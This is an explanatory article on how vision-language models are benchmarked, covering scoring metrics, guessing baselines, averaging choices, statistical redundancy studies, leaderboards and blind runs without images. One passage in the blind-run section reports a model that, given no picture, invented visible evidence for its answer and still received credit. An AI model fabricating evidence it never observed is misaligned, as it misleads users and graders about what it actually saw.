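# Evaluating vision-language models: broad benchmark scores and capability suites

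## How a vision-language model is tested and scored

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. A user can give it a photograph and ask how many people are in it, a scanned receipt and ask for the total, or a bar chart and ask which year had the tallest bar. Researchers compare VLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions. An item is one test question together with its image, reference answer and scoring rule.

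A broad benchmark tests many abilities and usually combines the results into one average score. A capability suite groups its tests by ability, such as answering questions about photographs, reading text, reading charts, solving geometry problems or locating objects, and gives a separate score for each. Together, these scores form the model's capability profile. What a reader can infer from either kind of score depends partly on details that the final number doesn't show, including the size of the image the model received, the layout of the prompt, the script that extracted the answer from the output, and the credit given for a near miss.

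### Encoder, projector, language model

Most current VLMs have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers that each describe one region. A small network called the projector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the question as a single input sequence and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

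The parts of a vision-language model differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a projector of 50 million parameters to join an image encoder of about 400 million to a text-only language model of 743 billion. The language model makes up more than 99.9% of the combined system. A language model this large can answer some test questions from general knowledge, so researchers sometimes add a blind run, in which the model gets the question but not the image.

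Lee and colleagues trained only the projector. Other developers train more of the system. The Qwen3-VL team first trained the projector alone, then all three parts together, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Vo (2026), in the VLM textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes models that feed the image vectors into the inner layers of the language model instead of placing them in the input sequence.

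### From image to answer

One question in MMBench, a broad multiple-choice benchmark by Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023), is "How many apples are there in the image?" It comes with a picture of apples and the options 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the right answer is 4.

A vision-language model first passes the image to an encoder, which cuts it into small square patches. The number of patches limits how much detail can get through. In the Qwen2.5-VL models, each patch is 14 pixels wide and the projector merges each group of four neighbouring patches, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). A picture of 1,120 by 840 pixels therefore becomes 80 × 60 = 4,800 patches, which reach the language model as 1,200 visual tokens. Qwen3-VL also handles images at their native resolution, so a larger picture yields more tokens. Other encoders have a fixed input size. The one in InternVL3.5 takes images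 of 448 by 448 pixels and uses the same patch width, which makes 1,024 patches, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). If software shrinks the larger picture to that size, each patch has to cover about five times as much of the original scene. Four apples will still be recognizable, but small print may not be legible. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reading illegible text, lists fixed-size resizing as a cause of lost textual detail. A test question about a price tag can therefore become unanswerable before the language model starts processing the image.

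Next, software puts the question into a prompt template. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe the template's parts in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*. Besides the question and the options, it has four parts that don't change the meaning of the question: an identifier for each option (A, B, C, D), a delimiter between identifier and option (such as a dot), a separator between options (often a line break), and an instruction to reply with the identifier.

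The model then generates text, and the tester chooses whether to sample randomly and how many tokens to allow. Rosenthal and colleagues turn off random sampling, so that the same prompt always produces the same output, and allow only the few tokens that an option identifier needs. Lee and colleagues keep sampling on, with a fixed random seed, and allow up to 131,072 tokens, which leaves room for long reasoning before the answer.

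A vision-language model outputs text, which a parser has to turn into a choice. In the simple case described by Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *MME-Survey*, the output is "The answer is A", and a script extracts the "A" and compares it with the reference. If a model writes "I can see four apples", there is no letter to extract. Liu and colleagues give such outputs to a language model, which matches them to one of the options or returns the dummy label "Z" if none fits. Lee and colleagues pick an option at random when their parser cannot read the output. An output that neither method can match to an option therefore scores zero under the first and, on average, the same as a guess under the second.

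Finally, a scoring rule, or metric, compares the extracted answer with the reference and gives the item a score, usually 0 or 1, and the benchmark averages these scores. When answers vary too much in form for a fixed rule, a human or an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference) can do this instead. Evaluation toolkits such as VLMEvalKit and lmms-eval automate the whole sequence.

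### The scoring rules

Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. It takes little compute and is reproducible, but it marks synonyms wrong. In an example from Liu and colleagues, "bicycle" scores 0 when the reference is "bike".

VQA soft accuracy deals with this by asking more people. VQA, for visual question answering, is both the name of the task and of an early dataset for it by Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*. They collected ten human answers to every question and scored a model's answer as

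accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1).

Suppose six people describe a wall as "white", two as "tan" and two as "off-white". Then "white" earns 1 and "tan" earns 2/3. Before comparing answers, a script converts them to lower case, changes numbers to digits and removes punctuation and articles. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) uses a version of the metric that leaves out each of the ten people in turn, computes the score against the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. With this version, "tan" earns 0.6, and an answer that exactly three people gave earns 0.9 instead of full credit.

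For questions about text in images, Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, introduced average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS). The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a normalized distance between 0 and 1, and the item's score is

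1 − normalized distance, if that distance is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

If an item has several reference answers, the score uses the closest match. One item from Biten and colleagues shows a train and asks where it is going, with "New York" as a reference. The output "New Yorl" has one wrong character out of eight, so it earns 0.875. They set the cut-off at 0.5 because they reason that an answer with half its characters wrong is probably a different piece of text from the image. The rule compares only spelling, so "Newark", which is three edits away from "New York", would earn 0.625 even though it is a different city.

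Some text-reading tests are scored even more loosely. According to the formula in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025), OCRBench gives full credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the output, so a reference of "2" would match "Exit 12".

Chart questions often ask for a value that a reader has to estimate from the height of a bar. *ChartQA* (2022) therefore uses relaxed accuracy, which accepts numbers within 5% of the reference and requires an exact match for non-numeric answers. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that this rule accepts 1995 when the correct year is 2008, because 5% of 2008 is about 100 years. Its own test allows the 5% margin only for values that the chart does not print. *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps the margin for ordinary numbers, requires an exact match for years and multiple-choice answers, and scores textual answers with ANLS. "Relaxed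 accuracy" may therefore refer to different rules in different papers.

Grounding items ask the model to locate what a phrase such as "the small red cup on the left" refers to, usually with a box. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and reference boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) counts a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, which is still the usual threshold. If a predicted box is the right size but too far right by 20% of its width, its IoU is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, and it passes. At 40%, the IoU is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, and it fails. Such a box passes if it is off by less than a third of its width, a limit that is generous for a car in a street scene and may be too loose to be useful for a button on a screen. Because a box with an IoU of 0.55 scores the same as a nearly perfect one, *Where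 Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve* (2026) also reports accuracy at 0.75 and 0.9 and a mean over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

### Guessing

A multiple-choice score means little without its chance baseline, the score expected from random guessing. For questions with four options, the baseline is 25%. Benchmarks mix questions with different numbers of options, so their baselines differ. Lee and colleagues give baselines of 26.4% for MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions, 12.2% for its harder successor MMMU-Pro, and 41.9% for the single-image tasks of BLINK, a test of visual perception.

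Suppose a model can solve a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, succeeding with probability c. Its score is s = k + (1 − k)c, which gives k = (s − c)/(1 − c). A score of 50% then corresponds to solving about 43% of the items in MMMU-Pro but only 14% of those in BLINK's single-image tasks. Models do not guess as evenly as the formula assumes, so the result is a rough guide, but raw scores from the two tests are clearly not comparable.

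The baseline also depends on the scoring rule. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that a program that answers "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71% under VQA soft accuracy, compared with the 50% or so one would expect. The score is higher partly because an answer needs only three votes out of ten for full credit, and on some questions both "yes" and "no" get at least three.

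Circular evaluation, which Liu and colleagues introduced with MMBench, makes a model less likely to earn credit by guessing. The tester asks each item once per option, moving the options along by one place each time, and gives credit only if every answer is right. In the apple question, the correct option "4" appears at A, then D, then C, then B. In the paper's illustration, the model answers A, D, B and B, and gets no credit because its third answer is wrong. A model that guesses independently each time has about a 0.4% chance (0.25⁴) of earning credit on a four-option item, but a 25% chance on a two-option item.

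Circular evaluation also catches a model that favours one letter. If the right answers are spread evenly, always replying "A" earns 25% on a single pass but zero under circular evaluation, since the right answer appears at A in only one of the four passes. The method cannot catch a consistent guess about content. A model that picks "4" because four is a common number of apples in photographs will pick it wherever it appears, and will pass whenever 4 is correct. Circular evaluation also lowers the scores of models that make occasional errors. A model that gets each pass right 90% of the time, independently, passes all four only 66% of the time. Scores from circular evaluation and from a single pass are therefore not directly comparable.

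### Two kinds of average

Once every item has a score, there are two ways to average. The average over items counts each item equally. The average over abilities first computes a score for each ability and then takes the mean of those scores. Vo notes that suites combining many tests use both weighted and unweighted averages for their overall score.

Consider two models on a suite with five abilities:

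| | Photographs | Text | Charts | Geometry | Locating objects | Average over abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Model 2 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Both models average 70 across the five abilities, but Model 2 is the better choice for reading receipts and Model 1 for checking geometry homework. Averaging over items instead may separate the models, but which one scores higher depends on the mix of items. If 40% of the items are about photographs, 30% about text, 20% about charts and 5% about each of the other two abilities, Model 1 still scores 70 and Model 2 scores 88. If those proportions are reversed, Model 2 drops to 51.5.

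Liu and colleagues report an overall score and scores for six groups of abilities. Qwen-VL-Max leads GPT-4v overall, by 75.4 to 74.3, but GPT-4v leads by 73.4 to 73.3 when the six group scores are averaged with equal weight. Neither gap is large enough to rank the two models. They differ far more on some groups, with Qwen-VL-Max 13 points ahead on fine-grained perception of single objects and GPT-4v 9 points ahead on logical reasoning.

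A model's score on a single ability has more sampling error than its overall score because it is based on fewer items. MMBench has 3,217 items in all and at least 125 for each of its 20 narrowest abilities. At a true score of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points for the whole set and about 8 points for an ability with 125 items. A five-point lead is therefore very unlikely to be luck in the overall score but could easily be luck in a single ability.

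## What statistical analyses of broad benchmark scores show

Separate scores for separate abilities are useful only if the abilities vary somewhat independently across models. If the model that reads charts best also reads receipts best and solves the most geometry problems, three scores give a buyer little more information than one. Researchers can check this with existing scores by making a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark or ability, then measuring how strongly the columns correlate.

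### How researchers built MMBench and MMMU

To build MMBench, Liu and colleagues first divided perception and reasoning into six groups and 20 narrow abilities, such as recognizing the style of an image or comparing the colours of two objects. They compiled 10 to 20 example questions for each ability, and student volunteers then collected more of the same kind. Over 80% of the questions came from the internet. For the rest, the volunteers wrote new questions about images from public datasets.

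Two filters removed bad items. If more than half of a set of language models answered a question correctly without the image, a person checked the question and removed it if it didn't need the image. If every VLM in a test group got a question wrong, a person checked whether the question or its answer was faulty. The first filter seems to have worked, since GPT-4 scores only 2.9% on the finished test without images.

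The overall score is the percentage of questions a model gets right under circular evaluation. Liu and colleagues kept the number of questions per ability roughly equal, so the 20 abilities have about the same weight, but the six groups they belong to do not. Coarse perception (style, scene, mood, quality and topic) contains five abilities, and the two fine-grained perception groups contain four and three. Perception therefore supplies 12 of the 20 abilities and around 60% of the overall score, which would have been different if the field had been divided differently.

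Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) built *MMMU* from a list of university subjects, collecting 11,500 questions in 30 subjects from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. According to the published version, *MMMU* (2024), technology and engineering make up 26% of the questions, science 23%, medicine 17%, business 14%, art and design 11%, and the humanities and social sciences 9%. The headline score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, so technology and engineering count nearly three times as much as the humanities and social sciences.

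An MMMU item usually requires several abilities at once. For example, one item shows three MRI images from a breast screening and asks for the cause of a finding in the left breast. A model can fail because it doesn't see the finding or because it doesn't know the disease, and the score is the same either way. The subject scores therefore break down performance by course of study, not by visual ability.

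According to *MMMU-Pro* (2024), language models could answer some MMMU questions without any visual input, either because the question did not depend on its image or because the models could work out the answer from the options and their background knowledge. The repaired version, MMMU-Pro, drops questions that text-only models could answer, adds more answer options, and includes a setting in which the question appears inside the image. Models scored 16.8 to 26.9 points lower on it than on MMMU.

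### Where current models stand

*MMMU Pro* (2026), Vals AI's public leaderboard for the MMMU-Pro benchmark, no longer adds models because the benchmark is saturated. In its final table, from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 is first with 90.64%, Claude Opus 5 is second with 89.88%, and the tenth model has 88.21%. Vals AI estimates a standard deviation of about one point for each score, so the order of the top ten is largely noise. Six models exceed 88.6%, the score of the best human experts on the original MMMU, not on MMMU-Pro.

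Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, which includes newer models, lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. Small differences between this leaderboard and Vals AI's mean little, because Vals AI uses a version with four options per question, where guessing scores higher than on the version with more options.

The available MMBench scores are for older models. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, reports 84.8% for GPT-4o and 84.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. GPT-4o now ranks 78th of 93 on Vals AI's MMMU-Pro table, so today's best models probably have little room left to improve on MMBench.

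The Vals AI table also shows why a statistical analysis needs clean data. Qwen 3.5 Plus is last with 22.77%, below the chance baseline, while Qwen 3.5 Flash, from the same family, has 81.91%. The most likely explanation is a failed run or answers that the parser could not read, but in a correlation the low score would look like a real weakness.

### Correlations, components and factors

Most of these analyses start from a rank correlation. Spearman's version compares the order in which two tests place the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, the formula is

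ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two tests rank four models identically except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Difficulty doesn't affect the result. If one test gives every model 30 points less than the other, the order stays the same and ρ is 1.

Principal component analysis summarizes a table of scores. It first rescales each test's scores to the same mean and spread, so that hard and easy tests count equally. It then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The share of total variance that the first component explains indicates how well one number can stand in for the table. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, this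 share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. It is about 8% for 12 unrelated tests and 100% for 12 identical ones.

Factor analysis adds an assumption about causes. It treats each score as the result of a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus a remainder that is peculiar to the test:

score on test i = λᵢ₁f₁ + λᵢ₂f₂ + … + remainder.

The weights λ are called loadings. A receipt-reading test might have a loading of 0.8 on one factor and 0.2 on another. If scene-text and document tests also load heavily on the first factor, a researcher will probably name it "text reading". The name is an interpretation, because the calculation produces only the loadings. Many sets of factors fit the data equally well, so researchers usually choose the set in which each test depends on as few factors as possible.

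### Six factors in four early models

Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, applied factor analysis to four VLMs from 2023: BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl. Four models are too few for factor analysis, so they fine-tuned each model on each of 23 training tasks separately and ran every resulting version, plus the original, on 29 test tasks. This gave 4 × 24 × 29 = 2,784 measurements. They rescaled the results on each test task so that the original model scored 0 and the best version scored 1. A negative score means that fine-tuning made the model worse at the task.

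Answer length had a surprisingly strong effect. Training on tasks with answers of one to three words left performance on other short-answer tasks almost unchanged, at −0.03 on average, but lowered performance on tasks with answers of more than 40 words to −0.85. Training on long answers lowered short-answer performance to −0.90. Two tasks that need the same visual skill can therefore look unrelated because one requires a one-word answer and the other a paragraph.

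Tiong and colleagues found that captioning and question-answering tasks mostly loaded on one general factor. After statistically removing its influence, they found six more. One grouped three captioning datasets. Two reflected answer format, separating free-form from multiple-choice questions even though many of these came from the same datasets. Another two distinguished reading text from reasoning and outside knowledge, and the last was related to spatial reasoning. Similar groups appeared within each format, including one for knowledge questions and one for text reading, which is some evidence that these distinctions are real.

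To test the factors, Tiong and colleagues derived them from three models at a time and used them to reconstruct the results of the fourth. The error was 14.2 for MiniGPT-4 and 16.3 for mPLUG-Owl, but 63.0 for LLaVA and 85.6 for BLIP-2. When they left BLIP-2 out of the derivation, the error for LLaVA fell to 25.2. BLIP-2 was the strongest of the four before fine-tuning, with an average score of 47.6 against 22.6 to 29.5 for the others. Tiong and colleagues conclude that the method is robust among similar models. But the factors reconstructed the strongest model's results poorly, which is a reason not to apply them to the much stronger models of 2026.

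### Redundancy in MMBench

The strength of the models also matters for MMBench. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results of more than 100 VLMs, which it calls multimodal large language models (MLLMs). It defined the redundancy of each ability in MMBench as the ability's average rank correlation with all the others, and calculated this separately for the 50 models with the highest overall scores and the 50 with the lowest.

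Among the bottom 50 models, most pairs of abilities had a correlation above 0.6. Correlations were clearly lower among the top 50. In that group, recognizing the mood of an image was still closely correlated with recognizing social relations, but celebrity recognition, which depends on knowledge, was fairly independent of the other abilities. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to the models' stage of development. In their account, weak models do badly at everything, so improving their basic skills raises all their scores together. Strong models already have those skills, so harder questions reveal their individual strengths and weaknesses.

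That may be right, but chance error would also lower the correlations among strong models if their true abilities are close together. Suppose an ability has 125 questions. For a model that gets 80% of them right, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. If the true abilities of the top models have a standard deviation of only 4 points, more than 40% of the variance in their scores is noise. Two abilities on which each model is truly equally strong would then correlate at only about 0.56. Among weak models, with a true standard deviation of 15 points and an average score of 50%, the same two abilities would correlate at about 0.92. The lower correlations among strong models therefore do not prove that their profiles are more varied. Repeated runs and more questions per ability would help separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the redundancy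 values change with the choice of models.

On average across 18 benchmarks, a random half of the questions ranked models almost the same way as the full set, with a correlation of at least 0.95. Ranking the top 50 models took more questions than ranking the bottom 50. Predicting the models' actual scores with similar accuracy took more than 90% of the questions. A shortened benchmark may therefore be good enough for a rough ranking, but not for measuring how far apart two models are.

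Two tests can also correlate weakly because one of them is badly defined. Zhang and colleagues compared four benchmarks for visual mathematics and found that MathVista scores correlated least with the others. Between 30% and 40% of its questions were not really mathematical, and many asked about ordinary photographs or scientific figures. When they removed the general questions, the correlations rose. Someone who looked only at the original correlations might have concluded that MathVista measured a special mathematical skill.

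### The audit of physical-AI benchmarks

The most detailed recent analysis is *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, August 2026). It covers tests for physical AI, meaning models that have to perceive and act in the physical world, for example to control a robot. In these tests, a VLM has to point to a free space on a table, say which of two objects is closer, or follow the layout of a room through a video. Navasardyan and Davtyan began with 51 benchmarks and 152 models, and kept 12 benchmarks that recent reports often use and 51 models with scores on at least eight of them. Of the 564 scores in their table, 405 came from model cards and papers and 159 from their own runs. They did not systematically repeat the published measurements.

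Navasardyan and Davtyan compared 12 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.487 between pairs, with no negative correlations. Two pairs were close to duplicates. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which both contain questions about objects in a single image, correlated at 0.876, and Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, which both test pointing, correlated at 0.860. They also predicted each benchmark's scores from the other 11, testing each prediction on a model left out of the fit. The other benchmarks explained 73% of the variance in Where2Place but only 32% in RealWorldQA, which contains questions about real-world scenes. The unexplained part may be a distinct ability or just noise, and the data are not enough to determine which.

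The first principal component explained 55.2% of the variance. This adds little to the average correlation of 0.487, since the formula above gives about 53% for 12 tests with that average. Navasardyan and Davtyan also calculated a first component for nine benchmarks that do not target physical or spatial understanding, including MMMU, document-reading tests and text-only exams. Across 32 models, the two components correlated at 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.97. Ranking models by the main dimension of physical AI is thus nearly the same as ranking them by general ability.

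They then removed the general component from every physical benchmark and correlated what remained. The average strength of the correlations fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6. The two near-duplicate pairs stayed close to 0.8, so they probably measure the same specific skills. But the correlation between EmbSpatial and ERQA, a test of planning for robots, dropped from 0.729 to 0.197. VSI-Bench, which uses video, and BLINK were unrelated in the raw scores but correlated at −0.363 afterwards. Among models of equal general ability, those better at spatial reasoning about video tended to be worse at BLINK's perception tasks.

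The 51 models are not independent observations. Eleven are versions of InternVL, ten are versions of Qwen, and nine more are Qwen models that received further training. Sizes within these families range from one or two billion parameters to over 200 billion. Larger models in a family tend to be better at everything, which by itself raises all the correlations. A sample with one model per developer might give a smaller first component, though Navasardyan and Davtyan did not test this.

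### Double counting

An average over overlapping tests gives some abilities extra weight. In the physical-AI suite, pointing gets 2/12 of the weight because two benchmarks test it, while spatial reasoning about video gets 1/12. Consider a smaller suite with two pointing tests that are nearly the same:

| | Pointing A | Pointing B | Video | Object relations | Average of four tests | Average with pointing merged |
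|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 57.5 | 53.3 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Model 1 has a higher overall score than the other model if pointing counts twice, and a lower one if it counts once. The weighting alone changes the ranking, since the models are the same and the measurements are correct.

Navasardyan and Davtyan did the same with the real data. They replaced each of the two near-duplicate pairs with its average, which left ten columns, and ranked the models again. Of the 51 models, 22 moved by three or more places. MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model for embodied tasks, dropped nine places and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 dropped eight, while GPT-4o gained nine and Claude Sonnet 4 gained eight. They do not claim that the new ranking is correct, since merging is also a choice of weights. A developer whose robot spends most of its time pointing at things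 may want pointing to count twice, but the extra weight is a problem when nobody has chosen it.

They also looked for a smaller suite by adding benchmarks one at a time. At each step they chose the benchmark with the highest product of the spread of its scores across models and the share of its variance that the benchmarks already in the suite could not explain. Four benchmarks, RefSpatial-Bench, MindCube, VSI-Bench and BLINK, reached 78.5% of the total for all 12. Where2Place had the second-largest spread, but they did not select it because RefSpatial-Bench was already in the suite. They measured spread with the Gini coefficient, which rises as the average score falls. MindCube and SAT both have a standard deviation of 11.7 points, but MindCube's coefficient is 0.153 and SAT's is 0.097, because MindCube is harder. The method therefore favours hard tests, and another measure of spread might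 select a different four.

Another remedy is to group tests before averaging. *Cambrian-1* (2024) lists its results under four headings: general, knowledge, OCR (optical character recognition, or reading text in images) and charts, and vision-centric. One of its experiments compares four training runs that balance the training data differently. The overall average ranged only from 53.7 to 54.3, but the score on CV-Bench's 3D questions ranged from 54.7 to 60.4 and the score on OCRBench from 36.9 to 39.1. These two scores peaked in different runs. A developer who looked only at the average could conclude that the balance of the data hardly mattered.

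### The case for a single number

Even so, one number predicts a lot. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models a single capability value and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty and a slope. They then fitted all the available scores, 1,324 in total, with one formula:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should get 50% on it. If its capability is half a unit higher and the slope is 2, it should get 73%. Most of the benchmarks are not tests of vision, but the method works for any test with a percentage score.

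The formula fits the scores well, explaining on average 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the formula reproduces the scores Ho and colleagues used to fit it, which is easier than predicting new ones. Still, a single value per model could not fit this well if models' strengths on different benchmarks were unrelated.

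A buyer needs more than one number when a model's benchmark scores differ from what the formula predicts. On GeoBench, a multimodal test, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. On a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the developers optimize for different things.

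How useful a single number is also depends on the range of models being compared. The 179 models include systems released several years apart, and nearly every ability improved over that time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, while the top ten at the time of their study were within about 0.2 units of one another. The single number is therefore very good at showing that a model is a generation ahead, but much less useful for choosing between this year's leading models, where the exceptions matter more.

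### Benchmark scores and users' votes

A single score and a capability profile can both miss what users want, which vision arenas try to measure directly. In the arena that *WildVision* (2024) describes, a user uploads an image, chats about it with two models at once, and votes for the better response. The site hides the models' names until after the vote. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings by assuming that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

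*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 230,000 conversations from an arena platform, covering 73,000 users, 45 VLMs and 138 languages. In 30,000 of the conversations, users voted between two models. Chou and colleagues also used 500 of the user prompts to make an automatic benchmark that approximately reproduces the arena's ranking. This is encouraging for automatic tests, but the benchmark uses the same kind of prompts as the arena, so it doesn't show that exam questions would reproduce the ranking as well. They also found that the style of a response influences votes, so votes are not a pure measure of correctness.

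There is little direct evidence on how exam-style scores compare with votes. Navasardyan and Davtyan found a correlation of 0.741 between the main component of their physical-AI suite and ratings from a vision arena. But only 12 models had both scores, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect. The correlation with text-arena ratings was 0.624 across 10 models, and its confidence interval includes zero.

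Chou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a base model on 200,000 of their arena conversations and another on an older instruction dataset. The version trained on real conversations scored 17 points higher on MMMU and 46 points higher on a benchmark of user-style requests. Scores on the two kinds of test can evidently improve together, though the gain was much larger on the test that resembled the training data.

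Tiong and colleagues built a test called OLIVE to imitate the varied requests that users make. Their six factors explained only 40% of the variance in its scores. Ordinary benchmarks from that time measured little of whatever accounts for the rest.

### What the shared factor could be

All these studies find that models that do well on one visual test tend to do well on others. A correlation between two tests shows only that they rank models similarly, so the common factor may not be visual ability. Two tests that both let models answer many questions from the text alone will correlate closely, just as two good tests of vision would.

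Language ability may well account for much of the common factor. In the physical-AI audit, the main component correlated at 0.871 with MMLU-Pro, an exam that contains no images, though only 16 models had scores on both. Fu and colleagues report that scores on broad visual benchmarks rise considerably with the size of the language model. Liu and colleagues compared LLaVA models that had the same image encoder and image-text training data but different language models. Replacing Vicuna-13B with the stronger InternLM2-20B raised the MMBench score from 66.9% to 72.3%. All six groups of abilities improved, and the largest gain, about ten points, was in logical reasoning.

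Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, did this on a much larger scale. They took 34 language models from seven families and trained more than 150 VLMs from them, using the same type of image encoder and the same recipe each time. They then condensed each language model's results on over 200 text-only benchmarks into one score, S, and predicted the VLM's average accuracy on 35 visual benchmarks with

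accuracy = A·S + (B₀ − Bₘ·S)·ln D + P₀,

where D is the amount of image-text training data and the other letters are constants that they fitted. The first term is the contribution of the language model. The second is the gain from more image-text data, which gets smaller as the language model gets stronger. The average error was 1.29 percentage points. The formula also worked for language models with 72 billion parameters, although it had seen none above 8 billion. For a fixed amount of training data, its predictions for these were off by 1.92 points for the base version and 0.70 for the version tuned to follow instructions.

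A researcher who knows how well a language model does on text, and how much image-text data the developers will add, can predict a broad visual score quite accurately before the model is trained on images. Li and colleagues kept the type of image encoder constant, so their result cannot show how much a better encoder would add. They also found that higher scores on some text benchmarks went with slightly lower visual scores, so text benchmarks do not all measure the same language ability.

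Language ability is only one possible explanation. Newer and larger models usually also have better encoders, more training data of every kind and more careful tuning. Because these improve together, researchers cannot separate their effects using a table of final scores, however many models it includes. To measure how much a visual score depends on the image, they have to change the model's input, for example by removing the image in a blind run.

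## Experiments that take the image away

A blind run removes the images from a benchmark but keeps the wording, answer options and scoring rule the same, so the gap between the normal and blind scores shows how much the images contributed. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of LLaVA-OneVision with language models of different sizes in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. On MMMU, a larger language model added more to the score than the images did. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about video, the blind score stayed flat as the language model grew, and the gains came from the visual input.

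A blind run takes less compute than a normal one because the model has no images to process. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, added a blind mode to the VLMEvalKit toolkit. The software deletes the images from every prompt, the model answers again, and a script matches the two answers to each question. Some researchers instead replace each image with a plain gray picture, so that the model still receives visual input. The two methods can give slightly different results. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tried both on a set of geometry problems with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, which scored 17.5% with the real images, 9.0% with gray pictures and 6.8% with no pictures.

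### Ways to answer without the image

World knowledge is the most obvious way to answer a question without its image. If a question names a painting and asks who painted it, a model can answer without seeing the painting. MMMU, which is made up of exam questions, gives models many chances to do this. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-4o 847 of its multiple-choice questions without the images, and it got 52.3% right, about twice the chance baseline. By the guessing formula from the first section, that corresponds to solving about 35% of them from text alone.

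A model can also rely on typical appearance. If a question asks for the colour of a banana, "yellow" will usually be right. Brown and colleagues give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer from the usual height of refrigerators. That answer will be wrong for an unusual one, but most test images show usual ones.

Finally, the question may contain most of its own answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 522 questions about images and videos that people find easy. In one, the model must say which recent process created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and what visible evidence supports the answer. Without the picture, GPT-6 Astra named a flash flood or a mud and debris flow, invented torn-away banks and uprooted trees as evidence, and received credit. The words "muddy channel" and "rescue workers" had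 already ruled out most other answers.

### Correcting for guessing

The simplest way to summarize a blind run is to divide the blind score by the normal score, but this ratio can be very misleading because both scores include lucky guesses. If a model scores 60% on a two-option test with images and 50% without them, the ratio is 0.83, which makes the images seem to matter little. But guessing alone would score 50%, so the model's whole gain over guessing came from the images.

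Ye and colleagues subtract the chance baseline first:

corrected ratio = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance).

The result is 0 if the model does no better than chance without the image, and 1 if the image adds nothing. For multiple-choice items, chance is 1 divided by the number of options, averaged over the items. For free-form answers it is 0. The measure follows from the guessing formula in the first section. Dividing the share of items solved without images by the share solved with them cancels the term 1 − c.

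Ye and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-3B on several benchmarks. Accuracies are in percent, and the ratios come from unrounded scores:

| Benchmark | With image | Blind | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse (multiple choice) | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
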